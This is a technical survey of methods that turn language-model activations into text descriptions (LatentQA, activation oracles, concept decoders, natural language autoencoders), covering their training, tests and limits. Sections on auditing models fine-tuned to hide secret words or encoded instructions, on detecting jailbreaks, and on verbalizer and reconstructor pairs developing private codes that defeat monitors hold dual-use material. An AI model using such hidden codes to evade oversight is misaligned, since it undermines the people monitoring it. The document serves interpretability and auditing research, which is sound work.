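LatentQA replaces the activation at each placeholder. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the activations at those positions grew to 20 times their normal size during training if they inserted the vectors after the first layer, and to 100,000 times if they did so after the second. They therefore add the vector, scaled to the length of what is already there:

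$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

For example, if the placeholder's activation is (3, 4), its length is 5. An inserted vector of (0, 20) shrinks to (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9). Only the direction of the inserted vector matters, so the oracle can accept vectors of any size from any source.

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

- 64,000 come from the LatentQA data on hidden instructions.
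- 336,000 are yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing datasets, on matters such as sentiment, tense and whether a statement is true.
- 600,000 ask the oracle to reproduce the text just before or just after the activations.

The last kind needs no labels, so any text can serve as training data. It also teaches the oracle to recover the input, which makes it harder to tell later whether an answer uses any other information. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only about ten hours on one GPU.

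### Finding what fine-tuning put in

The hardest tests involve models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hide information. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models, and the hidden information did not appear explicitly in any prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They told each model to reveal the word, collected its activations while it processed that request, and asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. A random guess from the whole vocabulary would almost never be right, so the oracle evidently extracted some information about the word from the activations.

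In a second test, the hidden information was an encoded instruction that the model had learned to decode and follow. The oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method, but clever prompting of the model worked better than either. In a third test, the oracle scored 97% at identifying the gender a model had learned to assume for its user.

The oracle can also describe how two models' activations differ. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad financial, medical or sporting advice mixed with ordinary chat. They ran each model and its original on a harmless request for a joke, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and asked the oracle what was happening in the text. An automated auditor then used the oracle's answers to guess what the fine-tuning had been about. It scored an average of 2 out of 5, which means it identified the subject but not that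 the advice was bad. A specialised method that needed separate tuning for each task did no better. A higher score may not have been possible, because five of the six models behaved almost normally outside their subject.

Karvonen and colleagues left the least room for guessing in a test with 100 fictional people, whose attributes they shuffled so that names gave no clue to them (Ahmed Hassan might come from Italy and like jollof rice). They fine-tuned models on biographies of these people, gave each model only "My name is" and a name, and asked the oracle about the person's favourite food, sport and other attributes. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained reader to 14% for the full oracle. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, it was 35%. The activations may not have contained much more information, since Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues got only 25% in related work from probes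 trained for the purpose.

More varied training data generally helped. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, oracles did best when trained on all three kinds of data, and in the other two the difference from the best was within the margin of error. Adding a kind of data also adds examples, so Karvonen and colleagues ran a comparison on Qwen3 8B with the total fixed at 400,000 examples. Using 60% of them for reproducing text improved most scores, even though this left fewer examples of questions and answers. Training on the full million examples improved the results further.

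### Sixteen concepts at a time

Neither LatentQA nor an activation oracle shows how it reached an answer. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, put a narrow passage between the activation and the answer that a person can inspect. An encoder measures how strongly the activation expresses each of 32,768 learned concepts, keeps the 16 strongest, and sets the rest to zero:

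$$h' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b)$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row for each concept, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the scores that are kept back into a vector. A decoder, again a copy of the target model with some trained additions, receives that vector and a question, but not the original activation. The encoder does not receive the question, so it has to pass on concepts that are useful for many questions.

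Huang and colleagues first train the encoder and decoder together on web text. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes 32 tokens, the encoder compresses the activations for the last 16, and the decoder predicts the 16 tokens that follow. They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the target model assumes about its user. A separate automated process describes each of the encoder's concepts based on the texts that activate it.

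The bottleneck reduces performance only a little on some tasks but a lot on others. On questions about a user's age and gender, which the training had left out, the decoder matched LatentQA once it had been trained on enough web text. Another test measured whether the decoder could detect that a prompt had tricked the target model into giving harmful instructions. The decoder beat LatentQA on average, but for one type of trick, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the score. In a third test, Huang and colleagues added a vector for a concept to the target model's activations while it processed only the word "Hi". The decoder named the concept much more often than LatentQA or the target model did. This is good evidence that the decoder was using the activation, since nothing in the text could have suggested the answer.

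The bottleneck provides a way to check a surprising answer. Llama 3.1 8B often gets comparisons such as 9.11 and 9.9 wrong. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, it mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases, and date-related concepts were among the strongest in over 90%. In earlier experiments, some of the same researchers suppressed neurons related to dates and the model's errors went away, which supports the explanation that date concepts cause the errors.

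A second example is less convincing. Llama usually explains its refusals by citing the user's safety. When asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept related to legal contexts was active in 48 of 50 refusals, which Huang and colleagues count as independent support. But the description of this concept also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on almost any prompt. The question also offered the assistant's own interests as one of two possible answers.

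Individual concepts may also need interpreting. For example, when the target model assumed its user was male, the relevant concepts on the list were for the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

### Wording and invention

The wording of a question affects the answers. Huang and colleagues noticed this in early trials, both with their decoders and when they questioned the target model directly. For the test with harmful instructions, they tried three wordings and kept the one that scored highest for each method. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each test with a hidden secret and used the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. Choosing a wording this way requires knowing the right answer, which someone auditing an unfamiliar model doesn't, so published scores may be higher than what an auditor would get from a first attempt.

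The best choice of activations also varies between tests. An oracle trained only on the LatentQA data found the secret word 4.4% of the time when it received the activations for the whole prompt, and 21.6% of the time when it received only the activation at the start of the assistant's turn. On most other tests, the activations for the whole prompt worked better.

Some of the sensitivity comes from the target model. The models that had learned about fictional people correctly answered over 80% of open questions, such as "What is Maria Silva's favourite sport?", but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is Maria Silva's favourite sport hockey?", which is close to chance. Oracles for Llama and Qwen did better on the yes-or-no questions than the models whose activations they were reading.

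A question can also suggest a false answer. Asking for the secret word, for example, implies that there is one. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train their oracles to express doubt. The oracles often answer with little evidence, and their wrong guesses look just like their right ones.

In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, a decoder clearly invented part of its answer. The researchers asked Llama for a large prime number and included the answer in the user's message as a secret shortcut. They then asked each decoder whether the assistant was using any shortcuts. In one reply, their LatentQA decoder answered that the assistant was using a pre-calculated list of prime numbers. The assistant did have a pre-calculated answer, but there was no list. The reply seems to combine the word "shortcut" from the question with the subject of primes from the activation, plus a plausible detail that was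 in neither. Judging how strong the evidence from a "yes" is would also require knowing how often the decoder gives that answer when there is no hint.

It helps to compare a verbalizer with simpler methods. Karvonen and colleagues had Qwen3 8B describe the film *Her* and found three errors among fourteen details. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, two of which were actual errors. In this single example, asking Qwen follow-up questions about its own claims worked about as well. Where a probe exists for the property in question, it takes far less compute to run, because an oracle has to generate a whole answer to describe a single activation, as Anthropic notes in its summary of the research.

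An oracle's answer can be correct and still mislead readers about the model. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has picked up several clues about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict where people come from might put the clues together itself and answer that the user is Irish, which would wrongly suggest that the model had reached that conclusion.

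## Whether a description comes from the activation or from the input text

A verbalizer can give a correct answer about an activation while getting nothing from it except the input text. The argument runs as follows:

1. An activation carries much of the text that produced it.
2. A verbalizer is a capable language model with knowledge of its own.
3. It can therefore recover the text, or enough of it, and infer the answer from that.
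4. So a correct answer need not show that the target model represented the answer.

Suppose a verbalizer receives an activation from the Dallas prompt and answers "Texas" when asked which state is involved. It could give that answer even if the target model had memorised "Austin" and never represented Texas, because the activation would still encode the word "Dallas" and the verbalizer could infer the state from that.

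The argument shows only that this shortcut is possible. Whether verbalizers take it is an empirical question.

### Recovering the text and then answering

In the comparison mentioned earlier, Li and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answered factual questions from the text alone as well as a LatentQA verbalizer did from activations. With Ministral 8B, the text-only reader did better, averaging 0.68 against the verbalizer's 0.61. Patchscopes scored 0.38 on Llama and 0.27 on Ministral.

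To find out how much of the text the activations contain, the researchers trained a version of Llama to write out a passage from its activations at layer 15. They measured success with BLEU, which compares short word sequences and gives 100 for a perfect match. With the activations for every token, the model reproduced unfamiliar texts almost word for word and scored 95. With only the last token's activation, the better of two models scored 13. It tended to keep the structure of a text but lose the details, for example changing "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" to "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

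An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from the recovered text. The table gives accuracy in percent for runs that used the activations for all tokens.

| Fact | Original text | Recovered text | Verbalizer at layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 82 | 82 | 78 |
| The country a food comes from | 58 | 59 | 30 |
| An athlete's position | 59 | 58 | 68 |
| An athlete's sport | 76 | 76 | 83 |
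| The company behind a product | 67 | 68 | 66 |
| A star's constellation | 43 | 42 | 42 |

Li and colleagues write that recovering the text first always gave better results at this layer, but in their own figures the verbalizer did better on athletes. That lead need not come from the target model's knowledge, because an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, and the verbalizer had learned to answer briefly, while ordinary Llama often rambled.

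These results support the first three steps of the argument for this kind of question, but they don't show that the verbalizer took the shortcut. It could have reached the same answers by reading the target model's conclusions.

### When the two models know different things

To separate these possibilities, Li and colleagues gave the target model knowledge that the verbalizer lacked. They invented 72 people with six attributes each, such as a country and a favourite sport, and fine-tuned the target model on their biographies and interviews with them. The target model then read "My name is" followed by a name, and the verbalizer answered questions about that person.

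The data had three versions. In the first, the attributes fitted the names, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes, and Aziz came from France and liked skiing. In the third, they made up everything, including people like Gravos Brixuna of Veloria, who plays Zephyrball. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the six attributes.

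| Attributes | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the name | 15 | 23 | 33 |
| Shuffled | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Made up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patchscopes did best on the shuffled data partly because it had many attempts. It produced one output for each layer of the verbalizer, and a question counted as correct if any output contained the answer. A text-only model with the same number of attempts scored 8%.

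The clearest evidence for the shortcut comes from a test on a target model that had learned the shuffled facts. The LatentQA verbalizer named the country the target had learned for only 3% of people and the country that fitted the person's name for 94%, so it evidently recovered the name and guessed the country from it.

The zeros for made-up people are harder to interpret. When asked directly, the target model could recall 50 to 92% of the facts, depending on the attribute. But it may not retrieve someone's favourite board game just from reading their name, and a verbalizer that has never seen the word "Zephyrball" is unlikely to write it. The activations may also have contained little information about these facts, since the linear probes mentioned earlier did poorly even with at most ten options per attribute.

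The researchers also gave the made-up facts to the verbalizer but not to the target model. A faithful verbalizer should have failed, apart from lucky guesses. LatentQA scored 27% and Patchscopes 37%, slightly higher than the 24% and 35% they scored when the target model was given the facts about the people in question and the verbalizer was given only facts about other people from the same made-up world.

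The verbalizer's answer can also come from the wording of the question. In one example, the activations came from a text about a New Zealand coin, but the question included the claim that the currency must be the shekel, and the verbalizer's answer agreed with that claim.

### The same words in different contexts

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) call the shortcut "text inversion". Activation oracles are especially prone to it because more than half of their training examples ask for the text around an activation. The researchers tested the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues released for Qwen3, mostly on the 32-billion-parameter model.

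In one experiment, the target model worked on 25 problems, each in a complete version and a version with a key fact missing. For example, the complete version of one problem gave the length and width of a swimming pool, while the incomplete version gave only its area. The researchers selected 54 neutral phrases from the solutions, such as "That means we only need to". They inserted the exact words from the complete version into the model's work on the incomplete one, then asked the oracle about the activations for those words. If the oracle had used the target model's state, its answers should have differed between the two contexts. It gave the same verdict for both contexts in 53 of 54 cases and identified the missing fact in at most one.

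This counts against the oracle only if the activations for those words differed in a readable way. The researchers could have checked this by training a probe to distinguish the two contexts. They did train a probe for another task, detecting whether the model had changed its answer to please the user. On that task, the probe had an AUC of 0.77 and the oracle no more than 0.60. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. The probe's score is probably too high because the researchers tested it on its own training data.

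The oracle also showed signs of answering from its own knowledge. Qwen3 knows about several topics that the Chinese government censors but often refuses to discuss them truthfully. The oracle detected censorship in five of nine answers when given activations from such conversations, and in seven of nine when given none. Its fine-tuning had apparently weakened the censorship it inherited from Qwen3. Nine answers are too few to show that activations made the oracle worse, but the results give no sign that it needed them.

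Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that some of these tests underestimate the oracles. The Qwen oracles tend to answer "no" to everything, so accuracy doesn't show whether they give "yes" a higher probability when it is correct. On a similar task about pleasing the user, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. The bias toward "no" cannot explain the low scores that Jakkli and colleagues reported for that task, because those were already AUCs, so the two results still conflict.

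Bauer and colleagues also changed the training questions to make the shortcut less useful. They split the target model's written reasoning in two and had another language model write questions about the second part. The answers had to be hard to guess from the words of the first part but plausibly present in its activations. On a new set of tests, where chance performance scores zero, this change alone raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310, and further changes raised it to 0.435. One of the tests presents the same words from different contexts, and the researchers report a significant improvement on it.

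### Facts that are not in the prompt

The best reply to the argument that descriptions come from the input text comes from target models that have learned something the text doesn't contain. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle identified a secret word that the target model had learned through fine-tuning. The prompt was only a request to reveal the word, so recovering the prompt would not have been enough to identify it.

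*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this reply with an experiment that ran the same text through three versions of a model, each fine-tuned on a different secret word. A verbalizer trained only on the original model gave a different answer for each version. Since the text was identical, text inversion can't explain the difference.

One can also remove most of the text's contribution by subtracting the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's activation at the same token. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions of these differences named the secret word most often at tokens near the start of the prompt. In Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, the best tokens belonged to the chat template, the markers that separate the parts of a conversation. These markers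 are the same in every conversation and contain no clue to the word.

Jakkli and colleagues also report a success. They added a weak vector for pirates to the target model's activations, which hardly changed the model's reply about its day. A language model given the reply detected nothing unusual, but the oracle's output included "the mysteries of the sea".

Verbalizers can get information from activations that is not in the text, but fine-tuning and steering may be unusually easy to detect. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model to have a secret can add a strong, constant vector to its activations, much as steering does. A conclusion that a model reaches in passing, such as Texas on the way to Austin, may affect the activations less. Success with secret words therefore doesn't show whether a verbalizer that answers "Texas" has read the target model's conclusion.

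### Giving the reader less

Another reply is that a verbalizer with only one activation can't recover the whole text. The drop in BLEU from 95 to 13 supports this, but an imperfect reconstruction can be enough to answer a question correctly. Llama still named the right currency 44% of the time when given text recovered from a single activation, compared with 11% for Patchscopes at the same layer with only one attempt.

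Restricting a verbalizer's input to fewer activations also makes its answers worse. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to revise its reasoning. The oracle's answers scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With about 20 activations it matched a model that read the full text, and with 50 it did better. Hallucinations also became rarer with more activations. But the additional activations that help an oracle explain the target model's reasoning also help it recover the text.

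### Separating the reading from the answer

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) separates reading an activation from answering questions about it. One model, the inverter, turns the last token's activation into text without seeing any question. A second model, which the researchers leave unchanged, answers questions from that text alone. A reader can inspect the text to check whether an answer came from it or from the second model.

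The inverter first learns to reproduce the original text. Zhao and colleagues then have it write eight versions of each text and score each version $\hat{x}$ against the original $x$:

$$R(x,\hat{x}) = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A$$

$G$ measures how well the second model can answer a question about the general meaning, and $D$ measures how well it can answer a question about a detail. $A$ measures how well the names and numbers match. The researchers use these scores to pair better versions with worse ones, then train the inverter to prefer the better ones using direct preference optimization. They repeat this for several rounds.

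On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the Llama-based inverter's average score for general meaning and details rose from 0.46 to 0.61 after four rounds. A smaller inverter based on Qwen3 4B scored 0.62, LatentQA scored 0.48, and an activation oracle scored 0.42. Training only on the better versions, without contrasting them with worse ones, barely helped.

On summaries of patient notes, the method invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, compared with 87 to 99% for the three verbalizers that answer questions directly. The rate was already 6% before preference training, so using two separate steps probably accounts for most of the improvement. The method found the correct name in only 3% of cases, and the others did so in at most 9%. Preference training raised the share of the inverter's outputs in which repeated phrases made up at least half of the text from under 1% to 28%. It also lowered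 accuracy on the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, the same as for a model that had no text.

For privileged information, the design has a more basic limitation. Zhao and colleagues score every answer against the original text, so the method learns to recover the input and gets no credit for recovering the target model's conclusions. The Dallas prompt shows how this could matter. Its only name is "Dallas". If the inverter also writes "Texas", one of its two names matches, so precision is 1/2 and recall is 1. The score for names is then

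$$A = \frac{2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1}{\tfrac{1}{2} + 1} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Writing only "Dallas" would score 1. This part of the reward counts the intermediate step as an error, even if the inverter read it correctly from the activation.

### Controls for a convincing claim

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), the conference version of the study by Jakkli and colleagues, calls for tests that text inversion can't solve and for a standard check with no activations. These recommendations and the experiments by Li and colleagues suggest four controls for claims that a verbalizer reads what a target model represents.

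- **A text-only reader.** It should have the same training as the verbalizer and see all the text on which the activations could depend. If it does equally well, the test can't distinguish reading the activation from reading the text. Bauer and colleagues trained such a reader early in their project and found similar performance, but they were too unsure of the result to present it as strong evidence. They note that an oracle that never beat this reader could still help to locate information or compare models, but would add nothing as a monitor.
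- **A mismatched activation.** Researchers can keep the question and replace the activation with one from another text, or remove it. An answer that stays the same came from the question or from the verbalizer's own knowledge. An answer that changes shows that the activation matters, but the verbalizer may still be using it only to recover the other text.
- **A reader that lacks the knowledge in question.** A verbalizer can't supply a fact it has never learned. It does need to know the words for the answer, as the zeros for Zephyrball and Veloria show, and a probe should confirm that the activation contains the fact. Shuffled facts about familiar countries and foods are therefore more informative than made-up ones.
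- **A case where the text and the internal state disagree.** The California intervention on the Dallas prompt offers a way to construct one. The text still says "Dallas", but the altered model answers "Sacramento". A verbalizer that reads a layer after the intervention should answer "California" if it follows the model's state and "Texas" if it recovers the prompt and reasons from there.

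## Descriptions from which the activation can be rebuilt

Another approach builds a check into the verbalizer's training. The verbalizer describes an activation, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original and far from most others, the description must contain information that distinguishes this activation from most others. Training doesn't require known correct descriptions, so any text can serve as training data. The verbalizer also receives no question whose wording could suggest an answer.

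Several people arrived at this idea separately. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed such a design in 2023 and called it a Consistency Lens, according to the acknowledgements in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). That paper, which Anthropic published in May 2026, developed the method for large commercial models. Chalnev independently trained a similar pair of models, called cycle-consistent activation oracles. Their descriptions were often plausible, but they lost much of what was in the activation and were mostly guesses about the surrounding text.

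### How the two models work

In a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, the verbalizer $V$ starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder, where the researchers insert the activation after scaling it by a constant. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs, $z$. The reconstructor $R$ is also a copy of the target model, but it keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map with a constant term turns its vector at the last token into a guess $\hat h$ at the original activation $h$. Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the two:

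$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2\right], \qquad \hat h = R(z), \quad z \sim V(h)$$

The size of this error means little by itself, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with the error from always guessing the mean activation $\bar h$. The result is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

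Suppose there are only four possible activations: (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The first number encodes whether a text is about Korean classes or a concert, and the second whether the event is at Cornell or Loyola. The mean is (0, 0), and each activation's squared distance from it is 9 + 1 = 10. If a description gives only the topic, the reconstructor does best by getting the first number right and putting 0 for the second. The squared error is then 1, and the FVE is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. The topic accounts for nine tenths of the variance, so it dominates the FVE even if a reader most wants to know the university.

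### Training

The verbalizer and the reconstructor start as copies of the target model, and neither can do its job without training. The untrained verbalizer writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Opus snippets of text that broke off at random points and had it list the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. For a snippet on Korean history that stopped at "Annals of the Jos", the list included the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. The verbalizer learned to write each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

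The two models then train together. Because words are discrete, the reconstructor's error can't pass back through the description as a gradient, so the verbalizer has to learn by reinforcement. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes a group of descriptions of the same activation, and each gets a higher reward the lower its reconstruction error. Training makes descriptions that do better than the rest of the group more likely. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the first becomes more likely and the third less likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor takes an ordinary regression step on the same descriptions, which moves its outputs closer to the true activations.

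A KL penalty on the verbalizer helps keep its output readable. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) follows the same recipe on Qwen3 8B, using a penalty with a weight of 0.01 that measures how far the verbalizer has moved from its starting point.

FVE rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain took several times as much training as the one before. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated finished training with an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Applying one to every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, and many transcripts in real audits are longer.

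### A description of a rhyme

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The description mentioned humorous verse for children and an animal going after a carrot, and it repeatedly named a rabbit.

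Much of the description was wrong. It quoted lines that appear nowhere in the prompt, and it gave "rabbit" as the last word before the line break, when the last word was "it". The claim about "rabbit" is probably the most informative one in the description, since it names the rhyme the model was about to use, and a reader who discarded every claim that was false of the text would have missed it. Editing the word in the description and steering the model with the result could change the rhyme, which is good evidence that the model had planned it.

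To measure progress more systematically, the researchers chose five kinds of task where they could predict what an activation should contain, and checked whether the descriptions mentioned it. Scores rose during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though some gains were small, such as Opus's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task. The researchers note that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five tasks, so the scores are useful only for comparing one NLA with another.

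### What a high FVE leaves open

FVE does not measure whether descriptions are true, as the example with the two universities shows. Every description could get the topic right and still get the university wrong.

| University in the description | What the reconstructor does with it | Squared error | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Takes it at face value | 0 | 1 |
| Always wrong | Takes it at face value | 4 | 0.6 |
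| Right half the time | Ignores it | 1 | 0.9 |
| Always wrong | Swaps it back | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, the reconstructor has learned to ignore the university because it is unreliable. A false university therefore doesn't make the reconstruction worse, so training does not correct it. In the fourth row, every description is false, but the reconstruction is perfect because the two models have learned a private code.

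Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to identify the activation, and that a description can pass this test while being wrong about what the activation does. They compare this to the problem with a model's written reasoning, which people take as a report on the process that produced the answer because training has made the two occur together.

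Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't require descriptions to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation. In early runs without the summaries, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text while FVE rose. The comparison between models also counts against using FVE as a measure of quality. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the two for Haiku throughout, yet it did best on four of the five tasks, although differences between the target models make this hard to interpret.

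### Private codes

If the verbalizer's descriptions carried hidden information in their wording or paragraph order, rewriting them should destroy that information and reduce FVE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried shuffling the points, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. Each change reduced FVE only a little, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or condensing the description to two or three sentences reduced FVE substantially, but a loss was expected because these changes also remove content.

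Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a consistent result in an independent test, which used a separate model to rewrite the descriptions from one released NLA. The rewriting worsened reconstruction 2.1% as much as substituting the description of a different activation did.

These tests would not catch the code in the last row of the table, however. A paraphrase or French translation of "Korean classes at Loyola" would still put the classes at Loyola, so the reconstructor would swap the university back as before. Detecting this kind of code requires a reconstructor that has never trained with the verbalizer and so has not learned the convention.

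Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran that test on small models and artificial texts made from templates with slots to fill, so the true content of every activation was known. Under standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in all five runs, and in each run the reconstruction depended on false claims. In one case the code occupied a slot that the target model hadn't read yet, so the activation couldn't have contained its value. When Dingeto substituted an independent reconstructor, the share of claims in the coded slots that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims kept their effect, which rules out the explanation that the new reconstructor was just worse.

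We don't know whether such codes exist in NLAs for real language models. A code is easy to establish in a template with a few slots, but may not be in ordinary text. But the evidence against codes in the larger models comes from rewriting the descriptions, which tests only for codes in the wording.

### Quoting the input

A verbalizer could also enable accurate reconstruction by copying out the input text. Because the reconstructor is built from the target model's own layers, it should produce much the same activation from the original text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find sentences from the input in some descriptions, but point out that the verbalizer cannot copy a whole training text because descriptions are limited to under 500 tokens and the training texts are longer.

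The limit gives less protection than it seems to, because a reconstructor can rebuild most of an activation from the last few words of the text. Bazzani and Mossing trained one to use only the last 12 tokens, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. This is within the range of the NLAs in the original paper, though the target model was different. So an FVE of 0.64 doesn't show that a description contains anything more than a short quotation would.

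In practice, their standard NLA copied little. The longest run of tokens shared by a description and the text averaged 2.8. A version that received activations from 12 consecutive positions copied 11.2 tokens on average and reached an FVE of about 0.8. It scored no worse than the standard version on most of their other tests, so the copying had not yet displaced more useful content.

### What the starting summaries leave behind

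At the end of training, the verbalizers still write in short paragraphs with topic headings, a format that comes from Claude's summaries. The instructions to Opus also asked it to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about", and to end with the role of the last token and what it implies. When a verbalizer writes that a certain word is expected next, only the choice of word can be evidence about the target model, because the form of the statement comes from those instructions whatever the activation contains.

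Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, which they did not study closely. For this stage they used mostly ordinary web-like text, which would give Opus less reason to speculate about an AI assistant's thoughts.

The prose gets steadily worse during training, since nothing rewards good writing. Part of the cause may be that the reward uses the logarithm of the reconstruction error. The researchers took the logarithm to keep rare, very large errors from dominating, and kept it after another change had made it unnecessary. In informal experiments without it, training was slower, but the writing was considerably better at the same FVE.

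### Which claims are false

Nobody knows the full content of an activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied false claims about the input text, which they could check. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary documents and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and judge them against the document. Haiku's judgments were sometimes wrong.

Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about people, places, or details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the subject. For a document about Korean historical records, the description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the document doesn't mention. Bazzani and Mossing give a similar example from Qwen3 8B. The text announced a Korean language programme event, with Cornell gift cards for the winner. The description correctly identified the Korean language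 and a university setting but placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago.

The researchers ran the NLA on each of the last ten tokens of a document and found that claims which recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. They recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to specific claims that recur. This advice works only if errors at neighbouring tokens are partly independent, since a false claim caused by a bias in the verbalizer would also recur.

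The reconstructor gives a weaker signal of whether a claim is true. On average, deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both patterns were too noisy to determine whether a particular claim was true.

The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as FVE rose. This suggests that reinforcement doesn't cause the confabulation, but it also means that more of the same training is unlikely to fix it. These findings all concern claims about the text. Claims about what the model is planning or suspects can't be checked against a document, and the researchers don't say that these would be true as often.

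### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto looked more closely at how much individual claims matter, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B. For each of 1,517 specific claims, such as a name or a number, the test replaced it with a false alternative and measured the change in the reconstruction. If $\tilde r$ is the similarity between the reconstruction and the original, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a claim counts as grounded when

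$$\tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c}) > \tau$$

where $z_{\neg c}$ is the description with only the claim $c$ changed, and $\tau$ is a small threshold. The descriptions scored 0.84 overall, but only about 2% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and 4% at the lowest threshold. Paraphrasing a whole description did little harm, while masking its content words ruined the reconstruction. The score therefore came from the gist, as in the third row of the table above.

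The 2% is a lower bound. In a control where a topic was known to be in the activation, the method recovered it only 28% of the time, so it must also miss many claims that matter. The result also fits the finding that deleting true claims harms the reconstruction more. Deleting "at Cornell" removes the idea of a university as well as the name, while changing it to "at Loyola" removes only the name.

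Probes suggest that the verbalizer made up plausible details because much of the real detail was missing from the activation at that layer. The probes recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as well as they recovered the gist.

Denamganaï reached a similar result with a different method, which uses the reconstructor to pick whichever of two descriptions gives a reconstruction closer to the true activation. The method picked correctly in all 320 comparisons where the alternative described another conversation, but in only 60.2% of those where the alternative differed from the NLA's own description in a single false claim. The second figure comes from 35 comparisons and has a standard error of 6.7 points, so it is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. A human reader without the transcript would probably do worse, since the reconstructor was trained with the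 verbalizer and the test compares its output with the true activation.

The test assumes that the NLA's own description is true. Verbalizers often confabulate, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which no judge could get right. Denamganaï stresses that every claim in the test can be checked against the transcript, so the results don't cover claims about the model's own processing, which matter most for oversight.

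### Knowledge the model doesn't report

The most encouraging outside result concerns information that the target model has but doesn't state. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3 8B blog posts, extracts from old books and English essays, and asked for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried for each question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text.

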